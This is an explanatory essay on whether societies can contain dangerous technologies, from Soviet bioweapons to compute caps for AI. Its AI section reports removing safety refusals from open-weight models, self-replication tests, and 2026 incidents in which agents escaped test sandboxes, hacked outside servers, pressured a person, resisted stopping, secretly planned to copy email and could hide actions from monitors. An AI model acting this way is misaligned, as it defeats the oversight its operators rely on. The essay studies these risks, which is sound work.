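In a command economy the state owns the laboratories and factories, so no company can develop a forbidden technology for profit. The Soviet Union also kept many of its weapons scientists in closed cities and let very few travel abroad. This seems to have limited proliferation. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that virtually nothing from the program appears to have spread to other countries. But the state itself kept building biological weapons after it promised not to.

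President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. American and Soviet negotiators removed the proposed ban on research and the provision for on-site inspections from the final text. The Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own program at the end of 1971, months before the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention took effect in 1975.

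The program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts its staff at about 65,000. Several plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

Scientists lobbied for this expansion, though no company did. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the scientists decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, which left Soviet biology decades behind. The weapons program was unproductive by the late 1960s, and Zilinskas reports that one of its scientists later said the military had considered ending it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had good contacts in the West and the Kremlin, then helped persuade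 the leadership that the new biology could produce better weapons.

Secrecy also silenced people who might have objected. Many recruits believed they were doing ordinary research. Officials later told the more trusted ones that the work was defensive, and revealed its real purpose only to those with higher clearance. Smithson writes that many scientists objected in private but had no free press, independent parliament or whistleblower law to turn to. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and moved production to Kazakhstan.

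Even the country's leaders failed to end the Soviet biological weapons program. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about it as many as 15 times, according to Leitenberg. Gorbachev knew about the program but denied it, and his military officials habitually lied to him. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the same officers in their posts. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so other governments could not tell whether the work had stopped.

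Central planning can't be the whole explanation, because the United States and Britain had also built biological weapons in secret. American openness even helped the Soviet program, since defense officials carelessly published technical details that Soviet scientists apparently copied. The programs differed more clearly in how they ended. Nixon could announce a decision and have the military carry it out, and journalists and Congress could check whether it had. Gorbachev had more formal power than Nixon but much worse information.

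The United States gave up these weapons while its main rival was secretly building more, and was not conquered. But it still had nuclear weapons, so its example is weak evidence about whether a country could safely give up its only deterrent.

### Authoritarian states with markets

China combines one-party rule with private companies and ambitious universities. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. The story came out because a reporter for the American magazine *MIT Technology Review* found documents about the trial in a Chinese registry. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article on its website praising the births as a milestone, then deleted it.

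The government then acted quickly. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. Guidelines from 2003 had already forbidden what he did, but they carried no serious penalty. In 2021 a change to the criminal law made implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to seven years. A ruling party that controls the courts, hospitals and universities can make such changes without much opposition. But the same officials had encouraged scientists to seek world firsts, and they had no independent press at home to warn them about this one.

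American companies are approaching the same technology more openly. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that were considering embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from Origin's laboratory in New York, where scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and test gene editors on them. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. Congress has blocked it since 2015 through a clause in annual spending laws that stops regulators from considering trial applications.

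Origin Genomics says it does only research, under an independent ethics board. It also hopes legislators will allow a related procedure that replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. *Otroci po naročilu*, on the Slovenian website Bibaleze, cites American and British newspapers and reports that Preventive has raised $30 million and considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Preventive's founder says the company has no current plans to implant edited embryos and will publish its results, good or bad.

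China punished the scientist severely, but only after three children had been born with genetic changes that they may pass on. The United States has kept companies from starting trials but lets them develop the tools and campaign for different laws. One case from each country is too little to show which system works better, and the American companies are still at an early stage.

The possible move to the Emirates supports the weaker claim, because a company needs only one permissive country. If each of the United Nations' 193 members independently had a 99 percent chance of enforcing a ban, the chance that all of them would enforce it would be about 14 percent. Governments can reduce this problem by punishing their own citizens for breaking the ban abroad, but they first have to find out about it.

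### Market democracies

Market democracies give companies strong reasons to spread a technology, but they also give other people many ways to object. Asbestos, a mineral fiber that builders used as insulation, shows both effects. By the 1930s doctors had good evidence that breathing it caused lung disease, and some manufacturers concealed what they knew. American use peaked at about 800,000 metric tons in 1973. That year a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that manufacturers were liable for failing to warn insulation workers. Thousands of workers sued, their lawyers obtained damaging company letters, and Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982.

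Liability worked better than regulation in this case. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the industry sued and a court overturned most of the ban two years later. Use kept falling anyway, to less than 2,000 tons by 2010, partly because companies feared more lawsuits. But the courts had taken about 40 years to act, and by then many of the workers were dying.

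Lawsuits deter catastrophes much less than they deter smaller harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that a firm worth $1 billion can earn $100 million from a technology that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's expected loss in court is at most $1 million. It will go ahead unless somebody makes it buy insurance or regulators stop it.

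Free speech has mixed effects too. Journalists can expose a danger that a company or ministry wants to hide, but publishers can also spread a technology that a government wants to contain, as MIT Press did when it printed Philip Zimmermann's encryption program.

### Isolated states

If competition makes containment difficult, containment should be easier for a state that shuts out its rivals. The most famous example is Japan under the Tokugawa family, which ruled from 1603 to 1868 and closed the country to most foreigners in the 1630s.

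In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan deliberately went back to the sword. Portuguese travelers had brought guns in 1543, Japanese smiths soon learned to make them, and armies used them by the thousand in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa to power. From 1607 the new government concentrated gunsmiths in one town, required its permission for each order, and then approved few. Perrin attributed the return to the sword partly to the samurai, a large warrior class that disliked a weapon with which a farmer could kill a trained swordsman.

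Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. The Tokugawa government used guns to crush a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, and regional lords kept stocks of them. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) describes how farmers used large numbers of guns to scare animals away from their crops. On this account, the Japanese needed fewer military guns because they had mostly stopped fighting wars. Perrin's critics make the stronger case that Japan did not give up guns, but he was right that the government controlled their manufacture.

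Japan's experience supports the weaker claim. The government could let its weapons become outdated because no foreign army threatened it for about two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, government officials and regional lords hurried to buy modern guns.

Early modern governments had less success with printing, although they usually tried to control it rather than ban it. A press was bulky and needed trained workers, which helped governments control printing through the printers' guilds. In 1586 the English government confined nearly all printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and let the guild of London printers search for illegal presses. The system collapsed in 1641 during the conflict between king and Parliament. Parliament restored a version of it in 1662 but let it lapse in 1695.

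Officials in France and the Ottoman Empire could limit who owned a press at home more easily than they could limit what people read, because they had no authority over foreign printers. French royal censors read manuscripts before publication, so publishers in the Netherlands and Switzerland printed the forbidden books and smugglers carried them over the border. The Ottoman Empire had a Jewish press in Istanbul by 1493, but Ibrahim Müteferrika did not get official permission to print Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727.

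### Small communities

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, probably make more deliberate choices about technology than any government. Each congregation of roughly 20 to 40 families has its own rules, which members discuss twice a year. They ask whether a device would weaken the community. Most congregations allow members to ride in other people's cars but not to own one, because owning cars would let them live and work far from one another. Many let a family keep a telephone in a shed but not in the house, where it might interrupt meals and replace visits.

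Amish leaders sometimes let members try a new device before deciding whether to allow it. This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since a congregation can withdraw permission before many people depend on the device. The rules work because neighbors can easily see who is breaking them, and because people join the church as adults and can face shunning if they defy it. Those who dislike the rules can leave. This approach would work less well in a country of 300 million people, most of whom don't know each other.

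Contrary to what the competition argument would predict, the Amish have not lost out by abstaining. Their population doubles about every 20 years. But they are protected by a state that uses the technologies they refuse, and they depend on other Americans as customers, drivers and surgeons. Like Austria, they have much more control over which technologies they use than over how other people's technologies affect them. They have to share the roads with cars, for example.

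### What the nuclear record shows

Political scientists have tested the effect of regime type on more cases, mostly nuclear weapons programs. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states were democracies when they first got the bomb (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India), so a simple count reveals little. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) that external threats and economic development were much better predictors of nuclear programs than democracy was.

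The type of dictatorship seems to matter more. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Way and Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the army and the ruling party, were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks suggest that this is because such leaders are especially afraid of being overthrown and few people can overrule them.

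However, personalist leaders may be worse at building nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers who interfere with their scientists' work make their programs slow and inefficient. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya both tried for years and failed, though North Korea's rulers succeeded. If personalist leaders were three times as likely to try and a third as likely to succeed, they would get the bomb as often as other leaders.

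These studies all rely on a few dozen nuclear programs at most, and researchers disagree about when some of them began. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Mark Bell, 2016) retested many proposed causes and found that most did little to predict which states would seek the bomb. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that democracy by itself prevents proliferation, but not to rank political systems.

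### Removing the rivalry

All these societies have existed in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world with limited policing and no reliable global authority. He argues that general protection against black balls would require both stronger policing and a reliable global authority.

If a bomb capable of mass destruction were easy to make, states would need preventive policing that could intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. If one government could gain by striking first, even perfect policing at home wouldn't help, and the world would need global governance that could make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons to cheat. A germ that anyone could make and that could kill billions would require both, because one state with lax policing would endanger all the others.

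Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around their neck that has cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. He does not recommend building it, and says he has not weighed all the arguments against it.

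A system for catching people who are preparing attacks would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If one person in a million were preparing an attack, there would be 8,000 attackers in a world of 8 billion people. A system that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each real attacker. It would also miss 80 attackers, and if each could destroy a city, civilization might not survive.

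Bostrom considers such a system in advance because a dangerous discovery might spread within days, while building reliable surveillance would take years. He also doubts that governments would cooperate in time, since even decades of Cold War fear produced only limited nuclear disarmament. One option is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on.

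### Objections to a global authority

The most familiar objection is that a government with these powers could become a permanent tyranny. People have overthrown past tyrants by organizing in secret or with help from abroad, and a world government that watched everybody would rule out both. Such a government could also make a successful attack more likely if it provoked more attacks than it prevented. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule drives some people to want to destroy civilization. If surveillance stopped 90 percent of attacks but made ten times as many people attempt one, the same number would succeed. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of this effect is a guess.

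A global authority would also find it harder to discover its own mistakes. When one country bans a useful medicine or permits a harmful one, people can compare its results with those of its neighbors. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. The Soviet program suggests that a world leader would also be easier to deceive than Gorbachev, whose officers misled him about it, because no foreign intelligence service would exist to contradict the leader's officials.

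The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that a global state would want dangerous technology because it would need powerful weapons to put down rebels. Bostrom suggests that it might keep a nuclear arsenal for this purpose. The state would also have a reason to suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its opponents. The essay argues that governments do not always solve the problems they have the power to solve, since many subsidize fossil fuels that they could tax. Its prediction that a global state would be murderous is less certain, because it draws mostly on the worst regimes in history. But the danger is real, since the Soviet leadership used its control over scientists to build forbidden weapons.

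Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent groups to consent before anyone used the system, and could show each official only the information needed for a decision. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in panic after an attack.

Nielsen is wary of ubiquitous surveillance but asks whether people could design a form of it that protected liberty and still detected catastrophic dangers. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet Apple seems to have done relatively little harm. He also thinks surveillance could be much improved, since most past systems had little outside oversight and no effective competition. This is encouraging about the design of the technology but less so about a world government, because Apple has competitors, answers to courts and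 can't put anyone in prison.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* proposes faster technological progress instead, assuming that every dangerous technology has an antidote. If a danger would arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 15, doubling the speed of all research would cut the unprotected period from five years to two and a half. But governments would have only half as long to prepare for the danger, and the argument fails if some dangers have no antidote.

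### Agreements on particular technologies

Both sides accept measures that stop short of a world government. The essay concedes that international monitoring has restrained nuclear weapons and that moderate policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with specific measures, such as tracking key biological equipment, running background checks on people who work in certain laboratories, and protecting whistleblowers. If one of these measures fails or officials abuse it, governments can change it without dismantling a world government.

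The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty may achieve little without inspections. Inspections are difficult because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and many governments have concluded that nobody can verify compliance with the treaty. Smithson disagrees, citing the United Nations inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons program among ordinary laboratories and factories, but the inspectors gathered enough evidence to make it admit producing and weaponizing biological agents. One clue was that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use.

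Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions, so it could not refuse the inspectors as easily as a stronger country could. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose American companies' trade secrets.

Nuclear and ozone agreements have done better because members could control a chokepoint or sell substitutes. Bostrom warns that such agreements protect people only against particular dangers, and perhaps only for a time. For example, rules for uranium and DNA orders would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass, metal and a battery, if such a bomb were possible.

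## How far is artificial intelligence still controllable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has a chokepoint while companies are building it, about as strong as uranium is for nuclear weapons, but almost none afterward. The most capable AI models are neural networks, each made up of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To train a network, a company uses thousands of specialized chips to adjust the weights until the network does its tasks well. This takes a data center that is hard to hide. The trained weights are stored as a computer file, which anyone who obtains it can copy.

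Whether people can still control AI therefore depends on which layer of it they mean.

| Layer | Who can stop or limit it? | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published ideas | Laboratories can keep new ones secret | No |
| Chips and data centers | A few manufacturers, owners and governments | Mostly, by switching them off |
| Weights that a company keeps | The company, unless someone steals them | Yes, by deleting them |
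| Weights that a company has published | Nobody, though laws can deter some uses | No |
| Running systems | Whoever operates the computers | They can stop the system but not always reverse what it did |
| Social dependence | The organizations that use AI | Slowly, and at a rising cost |

The ideas behind artificial intelligence are as public as those of nuclear physics. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and companies worldwide now use it. How they use it depends on the other layers.

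### Weights that anyone can download

After the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, it can take down the download page or withdraw the license, but it can't delete the copies on other people's disks. Even a limited release can have this result. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it publicly.

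Running an open-weight model takes far less equipment than training it. Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that the larger of two open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025 runs on a single high-end chip. The smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a weapon. If people use a model through the company's own service, the company can also monitor them, block them or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once people have downloaded their own copy, and they can remove the refusals by training the copy further on examples in which it complies. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200, using one chip.

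Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a model trained without texts relevant to biological weapons was much harder to retrain on that subject, though it could still use such information when a user supplied it. Filtering suits a narrow subject like virology better than a general skill like programming, which is useful to both security engineers and hackers.

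Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that they took about three months on average to catch up. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and an open-weight model that does well on general tests may still lag in a particular dangerous skill. But on either estimate, a company that keeps a new capability to itself delays its spread by less than a year.

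### Chips and the falling cost of training

The supply of chips gives governments much more control. As Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the vast majority of these chips, and a handful of companies, including Nvidia, design them.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks chips are easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a license, or connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of clusters. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip was by timing its reply to a coded message. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the sender, because no signal can travel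 farther and back in that time.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls the assumptions behind such controls "Big Compute". They are that few companies can afford the largest training runs, that regulators can find the data centers, and that the amount of computation used in training roughly indicates early on what a model will be able to do. The European Union's AI Act relies on the third assumption when it sets stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

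Kembery doubts that these assumptions will last. He lists five developments that weaken them: small models that need little computing power, models that developers train undetected, cheap additions that make an existing model more capable, computing spread across many scattered machines, and open weights. He suggests that governments should also control access to algorithms, oversee decentralized computing and protect sensitive information, but admits that each measure has limits.

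The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling quickly. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that it will fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in five years. Much of the saving comes from better algorithms. One study he cites found that the computation a language model needs halves every 8.4 months, which would reduce it about 140-fold in five years. The study's margin of error runs from 5.3 to 13 months, so the five-year reduction could be from about 25-fold to 2,600-fold. Kembery also warns that progress could level off.

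Meanwhile, the richest companies use the same improvements to build even more capable models. Governments can therefore use the chip supply to influence who reaches the frontier and when, but not to keep any one capability scarce permanently.

### Who loses when a company withholds its weights?

If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, withholding it only gains time, and it matters who uses that time. Commey models three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as foreign intelligence agencies, can get a substitute for the withheld model by stealing its weights, training a copy on its answers or using a foreign model. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, have fewer ways to get one, and opportunistic attackers have hardly any.

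In his baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43. Each group's chance of finding one at any given moment stays constant until it succeeds. The table shows the situation after one year, assuming that opportunistic attackers never find a substitute.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the company withholds the model | Increase if it releases the model |
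| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 100 points |

Releasing an AI model helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, because sophisticated attackers are more likely than defenders to have had a substitute anyway. It helps opportunistic attackers most, so whether release is beneficial overall depends heavily on how much harm those attackers do.

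The comparison between attackers and defenders reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. In Commey's example, attackers take an average of five years to find a substitute and defenders take eight months. Releasing the model then adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. The comparison can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

Commey compares four policies for an AI model: keeping it under the company's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. With his baseline numbers, the best policy is to give defenders the model 1.72 years before publishing it. He warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because his analysis caps the head start at two years. A head start also does little good if defenders are slow. If they take two years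 on average to deploy their protections and attackers need three months to find a substitute, the chance that defenders finish first is at most one in nine.

Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, the head start in 31.3 percent, company control in 18.3 percent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities. Wider ranges raised the share for company control to 32.3 percent, and narrower ones reduced it to 7.7 percent.

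The most questionable number in Commey's model is the fixed penalty for irreversibility. Commey applies it to publication because nobody can recall the copies, and sets it at 0.38 on the model's scale. If it were about twice as large, company control would score better than immediate publication with safeguards. Nobody has measured how large this penalty should be, and for an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic, it might be far larger than anything else in the calculation. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what to find out before a release than for arguing for or against it.

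### Can an AI system copy itself?

So far, AI models have spread because people copied them. A model that could copy itself to other computers, and pay for them, might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down, and could then keep spreading without human help.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested the skills an AI model would need to replicate itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as renting computers, copying weights out of a poorly protected system and earning money. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models did poorly at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible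 threat of self-replication. Later in 2025 it reported that the best models passed about 60 percent of its replication tests, up from about 5 percent in 2023.

Models had ten attempts at each RepliBench task. A model that succeeds 7 percent of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Ten attempts are realistic where failure has no consequences, but not where one failure alerts whoever is monitoring the model. Scores on separate skills are also a poor measure of a model's ability to complete an escape. If an escape takes four steps and each works 60 percent of the time, all four will work about 13 percent of the time. However, the tests predate several generations of much more capable models, and an open-weight model would not have to steal its weights because they are already on the internet.

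An escaped copy of an AI system would still need powerful chips, electricity and someone to pay for them. The owners of those chips would usually want to remove it, as the owners of computers infected by the Morris worm did in 1988.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, mostly during tests. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

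The most serious case occurred in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said the agents had been trying to solve the test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says they also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

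OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time by shutting down the computers they ran on, but it first had to notice them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the break-in took place from July 11 to 13 and that OpenAI discovered suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. Until that discovery, OpenAI had no practical control over the agents, although it owned everything they were using.

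Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by its own models. Meta and Google disclosed similar cases. In several of them, someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had entered a government site for health statistics in June and complained that the company took too long to reveal it.

Some agents were hard to stop or redirect. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities to pressure a real person into accepting malicious software. Anthropic found it very difficult to make the model stop, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that in October a company called Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never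 to give up. The agents began probing Epoch AI's website for confidential data. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real server's address and reconnected to it. The report is second-hand, and Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved.

Critics in the industry blame poor security at the companies. This is partly reassuring, because engineers can disconnect a network that should never have been connected. However, when OpenAI had its own agents attack its defenses in September, the agents found unknown flaws in software that many other companies also use, and used those flaws to reach the internet. Careful engineers can still lose control of an agent that is better than they are at finding flaws.

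None of the incidents in the Associated Press timeline involved a model setting up lasting copies of itself elsewhere. It is hard to say whether loss of control is becoming more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, up from a peak of 10.5 in March, but increased reporting could easily explain a difference this small.

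### Did the pauses hold?

OpenAI paused training twice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI started its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. On September 28 it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about unauthorized behavior.

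OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had repaired the flaws its agents found, restricted internet access and improved its ability to shut agents down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

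On November 18 OpenAI disclosed another incident, which had happened a few weeks earlier, so probably after the restart. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but it never ran them.

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a company can stop training for a few weeks and accept the consequences. They are much weaker evidence that the industry could stop for years, because OpenAI chose when to resume and its competitors were not required to stop.

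### Dependence on AI

A company can switch off a model more easily than its customers can do without it. Shu and Wei (2026) argue in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* that organizations will send more and more decisions through AI because it is fast and cheap. People will still formally approve the decisions, but they will have less and less time to examine each one. For example, ten employees who can each check 50 loan applications a day could check every decision if an AI system recommended 500 a day, but only one in a hundred if it recommended 50,000.

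Shu and Wei's argument for this kind of entrenchment is theoretical, and they give no data on how far it has gone. They propose that no AI system should make irreversible decisions on its own, control critical resources directly, or expand its own powers without outside approval. They prove that people would stay in charge under these limits, but the proof is less impressive than it sounds because the limits already deny AI systems most of the powers that would amount to being in charge. The harder problem is keeping the limits in force when a competitor saves money by relaxing them.

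Regulators have begun to act on the same concern. The Reserve Bank of India has published draft guidance that would require banks to be able to override, suspend or deactivate the models they use. A bank can safely turn off a model only while it still has people who can do the model's work.

### Is advanced AI uncontrollable in principle?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes that no amount of engineering will let people fully control an AI more intelligent than they are. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) describes four types of control, using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and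 drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for him.

Each successive type of control gives the passenger more protection from his own careless orders and less say. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or be safe, but not both. But the example suggests only a trade-off. A car that pulls over at the first safe place is reasonably safe, and the passenger still decides whether it stops. Yampolskiy would answer that he means the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

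One argument he quotes fits open-weight models well. Even if someone built an advanced AI and proved it safe, another person could remove the safeguards from a copy and distribute it, and nobody could recall it. But this argument is about people misusing copies, so it doesn't apply to a model that nobody else can obtain. To support the claim that AI itself will escape control, he could now cite the incidents of 2026, or Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger writes that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make sure that such an AI shares human goals.

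The lack of a plan for controlling AI does not show that no plan can work. Paul Christiano, who researches the problem, argues that early failures are weak evidence about whether a problem is solvable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic, objects that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has proved control is possible either. He is right that the optimists mostly offer opinions, such as one writer's estimate of an 80 percent chance of success. But engineers seldom have proof in advance that a machine can work, and no technology meets his standard of complete safety.

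Christiano adds that a proof that AI can't be controlled would help people agree not to build it, because no one wants to build an AI they know they can't control.

### Closing the way to it

Aguirre thinks people should agree, without waiting for a proof, not to build such an AI. He would allow, with strict care, systems that combine any two of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not systems that have all three at or above the level of the best human experts. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, so it would be allowed.

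His plan has four parts. Companies would report how much computation they use. Governments would cap it, initially at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. Regulators would license the most capable models only after their developers had shown that the models were safe. The United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, and then agree on how to check each other.

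The best evidence that this could work is that the chip industry is concentrated, so a few companies could enforce much of it. There is also some political support. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a declaration calling for laws that would bar models from the market if they fail safety and control tests.

The main objection is that the caps would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold a year. If that held for the most capable models, a system that needed ten times the permitted computation would come within the cap after two and a half years, and one that needed a hundred times the permitted amount after five. To hold capabilities steady, regulators would have to lower the cap by 60 percent every year. Better hardware causes a similar problem. The computing speed at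 which Aguirre would require reporting took about 1,000 of the chips in common use when he wrote, but only about 100 of the newest ones, which together cost some $5 million.

Aguirre concedes most of this and replies that a few years would still be valuable. He also accepts that others have rarely stopped a major power from developing a technology it strongly wanted, so his plan depends on governments coming to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves. A government that expects its rival to cheat would race to build it instead.

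Aguirre set his training cap above any model that existed in March 2025, and companies have built much more capable ones since. He warned that it is very hard to withdraw a system once people are using it, so the longer governments wait, the more systems they would have to withdraw. Delaying superintelligence also has drawbacks, such as slower progress against disease. Aguirre accepts them because people could still build it later, once they knew how to do so safely.

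### Is AI an ordinary technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs such exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies take a long time to reorganize around a new tool. That slow pace would give people time to find and correct most mistakes. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop AI from spreading, because they think restrictions concentrate power in a few companies.

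*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) supports part of this view, finding that people eventually brought printing, industrialization, nuclear weapons and the internet under new rules and institutions. It also observes that progress in AI still depends on investment and computing power, and so remains subject to ordinary limits. This account fits a Hindustan Times report that several American banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop them.

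Makrehchi proposes tests for whether AI is still behaving like earlier technologies. One is whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new systems cause it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and outside evaluators found many weaknesses, and OpenAI says it repaired them, but new incidents followed. Another test, which nobody can judge yet, is whether schools, courts and labor markets can adapt within years instead of being overwhelmed within months.

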